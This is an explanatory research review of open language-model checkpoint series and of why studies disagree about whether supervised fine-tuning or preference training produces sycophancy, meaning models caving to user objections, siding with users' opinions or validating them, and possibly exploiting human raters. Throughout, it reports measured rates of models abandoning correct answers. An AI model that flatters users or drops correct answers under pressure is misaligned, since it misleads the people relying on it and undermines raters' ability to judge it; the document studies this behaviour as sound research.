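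The last stage can contain preference judgments too. OLMo 3's Think models were trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of verifiable rewards and an AI judge's scores for general chat responses. The developers found that training on instruction-following checks alone reduced chat scores, and that the mixed rewards prevented this. The final stage's effect on the Think models therefore can't be attributed entirely to verifiable rewards, even though the stage is often labeled RLVR.

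The version number also matters, because OLMo 3 Think 32B and OLMo 3.1 come from the same DPO checkpoint but had different amounts of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 Think 32B had 750 steps, and the developers continued the same run to 2,300 steps to produce OLMo 3.1. The later release scored 68.1% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 47.6% for the earlier one.

SmolLM3 has no RLVR stage, but its final model still differs from its APO checkpoints. In *SmolLM3*, Bakouch, Ben Allal and colleagues (2025) averaged several APO checkpoints, then mixed in a mid-training checkpoint at 10% weight to recover performance on long texts. The final model therefore includes some weights from before preference training. Merging can change behavior noticeably. On the push-back benchmark, Yang and colleagues measured 48.0% sycophancy in the APO checkpoint and 42.6% in the final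 model.

### Templates that change between stages

Checkpoints in the same series can use different input formats. A base model usually hasn't been trained on the final chat template. OLMo 3's Instruct version started from a Think checkpoint but uses special tokens for calling tools, which the Think version represents as ordinary text.

Researchers may not notice that, by default, the template on the Instruct DPO model's card inserts a system message describing the model as a function-calling assistant with no functions available. If they keep this default for one checkpoint and write the prompt by hand for another, the two models will receive different prompts.

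The choice of template can reverse the sign of a result. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* tested OLMo 3 32B with factual claims. Capitulation fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.29 in the Instruct version with plain speaker labels, but rose from 0.25 to 0.29 with the chat template. Researchers should print the complete input for each checkpoint and, where possible, test every checkpoint in both formats. Yao and colleagues made this easier by ending both formats with "Answer:" and reading the model's probabilities at that point.

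### Whose preferences the models learned

In OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, a language model judged which responses were better. For OLMo 3's Think models, the developers created all 200,000 pairs by delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. No human or AI compared the two responses in each pair. The developers assumed that the stronger model's response would be better on the whole, and filtered out some unsuitable responses.

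These series are still useful for studying preference optimization, but they provide only indirect evidence about the exploitation of human raters. If people accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the OLMo 3 DPO checkpoint than from its parent, this would show that training on AI-generated pairs can make mistakes more convincing to people. It wouldn't show that the model had learned to exploit human raters, because no human rater had rewarded it. If the share were the same for both checkpoints, training on human approval could still raise it.

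Archangel, the Pythia summarization models and AlpacaFarm's human-feedback versions fit the question better, but their raters had different tasks. Some of Archangel's labels come from Reddit votes, which can depend on when someone posted a comment and how many people saw it, as well as its quality.

### Series with a missing middle

Many well-known developers publish only a base model and a chat model. Yao and colleagues tested three such pairs, from Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, alongside the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 series, which include checkpoints from intermediate training stages. Without an SFT checkpoint, researchers could not have seen that OLMo 3's score on the push-back benchmark rose after SFT. Some releases, including Qwen3 32B, omit even the base model.

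Meta has not published the SFT checkpoint for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using Tülu 3 8B's SFT checkpoint in its place would also measure differences between the two developers' SFT, because Meta's model was trained from the same base model but not from that checkpoint. A base-and-chat pair is better suited to measuring the combined effect of everything after pretraining.

### The mislabeling of text-davinci-002

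People can also be wrong about which method was used to train a model. In November 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3 model, davinci, and found that the newer model's responses were much less varied. It often gave nearly the same answer to an open question, and it strongly favored certain numbers when asked for a random one. janus wrongly attributed this to RLHF, and the post's original title included the term.

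janus's post assumed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. This was natural, because OpenAI had published the InstructGPT paper earlier in 2022 and offered text-davinci-002 as an instruction-following model, but hadn't clearly stated how it had trained each model on sale. After the post appeared, janus learned from several sources that the model hadn't been trained with RLHF, added a correction and removed RLHF from the title. OpenAI's index of models for researchers later confirmed this, listing text-davinci-002 under FeedME and text-davinci-003 under PPO.

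Using davinci as the reference model was also a problem, because OpenAI's index lists code-davinci-002 as the base of text-davinci-002. The post's comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002 therefore included a change of base model as well as the fine-tuning.

The loss of variety was real, and the correction changed only its explanation. Human feedback may still have contributed, because FeedME trained the model on outputs that labelers had chosen. But the post should not be cited as evidence about PPO, because the model was never trained with it.

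### Matching a series to a design

OLMo 3 7B Instruct is probably the best choice for isolating the effect of DPO, with Tülu 3 8B as a second lineage. Researchers can compare the public SFT and DPO checkpoints directly, then train any missing controls from the SFT checkpoint, as Blank and colleagues did for both series. They should use at least two lineages, because DPO changed sycophancy in opposite directions in these two. The OLMo 3 paper also reports a partial control for ability. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the Think SFT checkpoint worse, but DPO that paired the same kind of responses with worse ones improved it, so imitating the chosen responses can't explain the improvement.

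To study PPO, researchers can instead use the Pythia summarization series or AlpacaFarm, which both include conventional PPO with a learned reward model. The public Llama 3 pair that Shapira and colleagues tested is another option. OLMo 2's smaller models also went through PPO, but with verifiable rewards, so comparing their DPO and final checkpoints doesn't measure the effect of PPO training on human preferences. Archangel's PPO models are also a poor match because they were trained offline on fixed responses with rewards of +1 or −1, without a reward model.

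The Pythia summarization series is also the simplest one to add best-of-n to, because each size comes with its SFT checkpoint and the reward model used for PPO, and the models are small enough to make large values of $n$ practical. A careful checker can compare every claim in a summary with the original post and record which unsupported claims the raters missed, even though there is no single right summary. AlpacaFarm allows a similar comparison on general instructions, but its human-feedback PPO model needs to be paired with the reward model fitted to human labels, not the one fitted to simulated labels.

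Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also have public reward models, which the developers used to initialize PPO's value model, the network that predicts future reward. The DPO models' preferences didn't come from these reward models. Best-of-n sampling with one of them can show what similar preference data favor, but it doesn't reproduce the objective that DPO optimized.

OLMo 3 is the best option for auditing training data. Its developers published the exact mixes used at each stage of base training and the larger pools they drew from. They also released samples of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training. An audit should cover the SFT data as well as the preference pairs, since Yang and colleagues estimate that OLMo 3 saw about 17 times as many examples during SFT as during preference training. Tülu 3 is harder to audit in one respect, since Blank and colleagues couldn't determine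 which model wrote each response in its preference data.

Even in a fully open dataset, some of the responses came from closed models, whose own preference data are unavailable. For the reinforcement learning stages, the release includes prompts and rewards but not the responses the model generated during training, so an auditor can't see which responses earned a reward.

To test whether a dataset caused a behavior, researchers have to change the dataset and train the model again. OLMo 2 1B is small enough to make this practical. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarted its training from the end of the first pretraining stage, with some of the data replaced, and continued through mid-training, SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. The study saved a checkpoint every 500 updates during DPO. It examined whether one can detect that a model had trained on a text, but the same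 procedure would also work for testing the effect of removing flattering conversations or AI-written responses.

Archangel suits comparisons between preference methods because its models were trained on the same feedback data and include versions with and without SFT. OLMo 3's RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, can help show what reinforcement learning does without earlier SFT or DPO.

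### What is still missing

As of October 2026, none of these series combines a recent general-purpose chat model with human preference labels, the reward model fitted to them, and checkpoints from throughout a PPO run. Researchers must choose between current models with AI labels and older, smaller models with human labels. If the two kinds of series gave different results, it would be hard to tell whether the labels, the algorithm or the models' abilities caused the difference.

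Most series also provide only one main run per stage. A developer may have tried several learning rates and random seeds, but usually publishes the checkpoint that did best on its tests. Outsiders can't see how much behavior varied among the others, and a small difference between SFT and DPO could be peculiar to the chosen run. The standard releases also lack control runs with reversed labels, a length reward or a correctness reward.

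Human verdicts on outputs with known answers are also missing, and a false positive rate can't be calculated without them. Researchers could collect them for existing checkpoints without training anything. The Pythia summarization models would be a good place to start, because raters could judge single summaries, best-of-n selections and PPO summaries of the same posts.

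## Why do studies of the same checkpoints disagree about where sycophancy arises?

Two research groups tested the same public SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct but disagree about what preference training did to the model. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training probably isn't the main cause of sycophancy, because most of the behavior is already there after SFT. Blank and colleagues found that the model's sycophancy rate more than doubled during DPO.

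### Three benchmarks, three model families

Yang and colleagues tested each public stage of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three benchmarks.

The researchers ran SycEval, the push-back benchmark, on 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. The opinion benchmark uses Perez and colleagues' biographical questions, on which an unbiased model would side with the user 50% of the time. ELEPHANT covers requests for personal advice, forum posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and statements that rest on doubtful assumptions. Its overall score here averages four rates. Two measure how often the model validates the user's feelings, one measures how often it avoids direct guidance, and one measures how often it accepts the user's framing.

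| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final | SFT score as a share of the preference-trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% | 111% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 95% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 113% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 100% |
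| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% | 97% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 92% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% | 103% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 95% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 101% |

In every case, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model and at least 85% as high as the final model. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

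The OLMo 3 rows show how much the answer depends on the reference model. On SycEval, the final model scores lower than the base model but higher than the SFT checkpoint. On ELEPHANT, it scores 33.9 points above the base model but only 2.9 above the SFT checkpoint. On opinions, it scores 13.9 points above the SFT checkpoint, but 11.7 of those points come from RLVR, which followed preference training.

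Whether the SFT stage looks good or bad can also depend on the reference model. SmolLM3's SFT checkpoint scored 12.5 points lower than its base model on SycEval, but 28.9 points higher than the mid-training checkpoint between them, which scored 24.5%.

### Ratios and differences

The 92% figure compares two levels, so it doesn't measure how much of the sycophancy SFT caused. By the same calculation, OLMo 3's base model already had 88% of the DPO checkpoint's opinion score, and a model that took sides at random would have had 61%.

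Ratios also make changes near the top of a scale look small. Rises from 10% to 20% and from 80% to 90% are both 10 points and are equal in log-odds, but the earlier score is 50% of the later one in the first case and 89% in the second. SmolLM3's SFT checkpoint scored 91.8% on opinions, so even if a later checkpoint had reached the maximum of 100%, the SFT score would still have been 91.8% of it.

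In Tülu 3's opinion scores, how much DPO seems to contribute to sycophancy depends on the measure. The SFT checkpoint sided with the user in 84.8% of responses and the DPO checkpoint in 92.0%. DPO seems unimportant when the scores are compared as a ratio, because the SFT score is already 92% of the DPO score. However, the share of responses that went against the user fell by almost half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. In log-odds, SFT added 0.77 and DPO added 0.72, so the two stages contributed about equally.

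The increase in Blank and colleagues' study looks larger as a ratio for the opposite reason. Their SFT checkpoint started at only 12.5%. If their 19.1-point rise had started from the 60.5% that Yang and colleagues measured, the SFT score would have been 76% of the DPO score instead of 40%. But the choice of scale doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the log-odds rose by 1.17 during DPO in Blank and colleagues' study and by only 0.14 on SycEval.

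### Objections that name a wrong answer

The biggest known difference between the tests is what the user says. For each question that a checkpoint got right, Yang and colleagues had a language model invent a wrong answer, an argument for it, and a journal article supporting it. The rebuttals all named the wrong answer and came in four strengths: a plain contradiction, a claim to be an expert, the argument, and the fake citation.

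The researchers used each rebuttal in two ways, which gave eight per question. In one, the user objected after the model had answered. In the other, a new conversation began with a note giving the wrong answer, followed by the question. The model never received all eight in a row, so their number affects the average but doesn't build up pressure within a conversation. The half placed before the question tested whether the model follows a claim in the prompt, not whether it abandons an answer it has already given.

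Blank and colleagues' main result comes from objections that don't name another answer. Adding or substituting the six that do changes the result for OLMo 3:

| Objections | SFT checkpoint | DPO checkpoint | SFT rate as a share of DPO rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 that name no alternative | 12.5% | 31.6% | 40% |
| All 17 | 42.5% | 54.6% | 78% |
| 6 that name a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 101% |

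A researcher could therefore use the same checkpoints, questions and scoring method and report either that sycophancy more than doubled or that it didn't change, depending on the objections they chose. Blank and colleagues argue that the choice of objections doesn't affect their findings about differences between models, because most models kept their rank. But the difference between these two checkpoints disappears when the user names an answer, because the SFT checkpoint is already close to 100%.

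### Which questions count

Blank and colleagues used questions that all of their models had answered correctly. These questions make up about 7% of the MMLU test set and are mostly simple and factual. Using the same questions for every checkpoint makes the comparison fair, but models probably change their answers to easy questions less often, which would help explain the low starting rate.

In Yang and colleagues' SycEval test, each checkpoint faced rebuttals only on questions it had answered correctly, so the mix of questions changed from one checkpoint to the next. During OLMo 3's DPO stage, the sycophancy rate rose from 46.9% to 53.5% in mathematics but fell from 86.7% to 82.2% in medicine. The published rates imply that mathematics supplied about two thirds of the cases, which is why the overall rate rose by 3.3 points. With equal weight for each subject, it would have risen by about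 1 point.

For Tülu 3, the mix of subjects can determine whether SFT appears to raise or lower the sycophancy rate. Between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, the rate fell by 27.0 points in mathematics and rose by 18.4 points in medicine. The overall rate fell from 59.0% to 50.9%. But mathematics made up only about a third of the base model's cases and more than half of the SFT checkpoint's, because SFT made the model better at mathematics relative to medicine. With the base model's mix of subjects, the SFT checkpoint's overall rate would have been about 62%, slightly higher than before SFT.

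### Base models' discarded answers

Filtering out incoherent responses affects any claim about what happened before SFT. Many of the base models' ELEPHANT responses were incoherent, so Yang and colleagues used only the coherent ones for the base scores in their main table. For OLMo 3, the coherent responses were 36% of those to advice requests, 15% of those to forum posts and 23% of those to statements. Its base score is 52.9% with this filter and 36.9% without it, so the rise during SFT is either 31 or 47 points. Neither figure is clearly right, since the 31-point rise is based on an unusual minority of responses and the 47-point rise counts incoherent text as not sycophantic.

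The base models' high SycEval scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark has no neutral follow-up, such as asking the model to repeat its answer, and so can't separate yielding to the user from instability. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that an earlier OLMo 3 checkpoint reversed its answer almost half of the time after a neutral remark. Some of the base model's 78.4% may therefore have nothing to do with the user's opinion.

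These problems matter much less for the disagreement over DPO. At least 93% of the ELEPHANT responses from OLMo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints passed the coherence filter, and their scores were almost the same with and without it.

### What the averages hide

The preference stage raised all three scores for OLMo 3, and scores fell only for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. The average across the nine comparisons hides this difference. The SFT score averaged 100.9% of the preference-trained score, which on its own suggests that preference training had no overall effect.

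SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 aren't independent evidence, because they share preference data. SmolLM3's preference pairs for replies without reasoning came from Tülu 3's dataset, and Yang and colleagues ran SycEval on SmolLM3 with reasoning turned off. The SycEval rate fell by 5.4 points in SmolLM3 and 5.8 in Tülu 3. It rose in OLMo 3, where nearly half of the pairs came from delta learning. This pattern fits Blank and colleagues' evidence that such pairs increase sycophancy, although the families also differ in many other ways. An average over the three families mainly reflects how many of them used each kind of preference data.

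Averaging within ELEPHANT also hides large changes. DPO raised OLMo 3's overall score by 4.0 points, but that score leaves out three of the seven rates the researchers measured. One is how often a model avoided direct guidance in reply to the forum posts, which DPO raised by 18.1 points in OLMo 3 and 15.7 in Tülu 3. Another, how often a model accepted the poster's framing, fell by 17.2 points in OLMo 3. DPO thus made OLMo 3 more validating and less direct with people who had behaved badly, but also more willing to question their account.

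Researchers don't agree on which of these behaviors count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it includes, especially when a model spares the user's feelings through its tone or by softening criticism. The paper also notes that two benchmarks ranked Gemini very differently in their original studies, with SycEval rating it the most sycophantic model and ELEPHANT the least. Given that difference, it isn't surprising that benchmarks also disagree about training stages.

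### Separating influence from firmness

Yao and colleagues designed their study to explain why earlier results conflicted. Their 13 checkpoints come from five lineages, and only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 include the intermediate stages.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions from four datasets and read the probability of each answer letter, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Let $a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the answer that the claim names. The model's lead is

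$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(a) - \log p_0(x),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the claim. If $\text{gap}(s)$ is the lead after the claim, the claim's influence is

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s).$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model's original answer leads by 1 and a claim pushes the model toward $x$ by 2, so it switches. A chat model whose original answer leads by 5 doesn't switch even if the same claim pushes it by 4. The chat model looks more resistant, although the claim influenced it twice as much.

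This situation is realistic, because post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20 but changed accuracy by only a few points on three of the four datasets. When the prompt contained a claim, the chat models changed their answers less often than their base models did, mostly because they held their answers more firmly, not because the claim had less influence. The fall in OLMo 3's SycEval rate during SFT could have a similar cause, since half of those rebuttals were claims placed before the question.

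To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by how far the correct answer led the other options. They found two behaviors with different origins. One was deference to claims in the prompt, which every base model already showed. Part of this was simple priming, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor stating that the answer is B.

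Backing down in conversation mostly appeared later. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could measure abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and 6–52% of their firmest. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint backed down most, and DPO reduced the behavior. In OLMo 2, backing down increased at each stage from SFT to release. The researchers had to leave out OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

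The results changed again when the user's reply named a wrong answer. The models trained beyond the base stage then switched in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same claim was in the original prompt. Llama 3.1's base model switched about half the time, however firm its answer was. This is close to the 59.0% that Yang and colleagues measured for the same base model on SycEval, where every rebuttal named an answer. A base model can evidently keep its answer after a bare objection but switch when the user suggests a specific alternative.

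Yao and colleagues' study supports Yang and colleagues' view that preference training doesn't have to start the behavior, since both SFT checkpoints in the study already backed down. But it doesn't support tracing all sycophancy to pretraining, because the base models mostly resisted bare objections. Sycophancy in OLMo 2 rose further during DPO, which resembles what Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3. Yao and colleagues didn't test OLMo 3, so their study can't show which estimate of its DPO stage is better.

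### What training data can show about cause

Yang and colleagues also scored each training dataset by how strongly it activated a sycophancy direction inside the model. They computed this direction by averaging, over 450 opinion questions, the difference between the model's activations when it gave the answer that agreed with the user and when it gave the other answer.

Average scores were similar for SFT and preference examples in SmolLM3, higher for preference examples in OLMo 3, and higher for SFT examples in Tülu 3. But the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, so the researchers infer that most exposure to sycophantic data came from SFT. They call this evidence suggestive and say it doesn't establish a cause.

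One reason for that caution is that the method is weakest for OLMo 3, the model at the center of the disagreement. To check that the direction mattered, the researchers added it to the models' activations while the models answered 20 new prompts. A language model then rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The ratings rose by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3, at the layer used to score its data, they rose by only 0.8, which is well within the margin of error. Another reason is that Tülu 3's datasets ranked in almost unrelated orders depending on whether the researchers used the final model's direction or the base model's (a rank correlation of 0.18).

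The highest-scoring datasets don't look very sycophantic. Those for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 contain math problems about invented people, such as a farmer who wants to weigh his cows, and SmolLM3's contains summaries of friendly messages. The direction may partly detect personal or cheerful text. Pretraining text scored lowest, yet OLMo 3's base model still sided with the user's opinion 71.6% of the time, so exposure measured this way is a poor guide to when sycophancy appears.

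The amount of data is also a weak measure of its effect. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and the chosen responses activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones in all three families. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on their delta-learning pairs, the number of examples stayed the same, but the model almost stopped giving in to objections that offered no argument. Yang and colleagues didn't retrain a model on altered data, so they couldn't test for a cause directly.

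### What both sides can accept

The two groups agree about the direction of several changes. Both found that Tülu 3 backed down less often after its official DPO stage and that OLMo 3 backed down more often on their main push-back measures. Yang and colleagues could accept that OLMo 3's preference data made it much more likely to give in to a bare objection. Blank and colleagues could accept that the model was already very sycophantic after SFT, since their own SFT checkpoint nearly always gave in when the user named a wrong answer. Neither set of results supports a general rule about preference training, because Blank and colleagues reversed the effect of that training on Tülu 3's response to bare objections by replacing only the responses in the preference data.

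The size of the increase in OLMo 3 is still unsettled. Running both sets of objections on both sets of questions, using only questions that the SFT and DPO checkpoints both answer correctly, could show how much of the gap comes from the objections and how much from the questions. If the bare objections also produced a large rise in mathematics and medicine, the wording would be the main reason the studies disagree. If they produced a large rise only on the easy factual questions, the choice of questions would matter more.

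All of these results are automatic scores. Yang and colleagues used language models as judges, while the other two groups scored the answer letter that the model chose. No person judged whether an answer was right, so none of the three studies measured whether models exploit raters. How readily a model drops a correct answer when a user objects may not predict how well it can persuade people of a wrong one, and even a model that never backs down may be very good at it.
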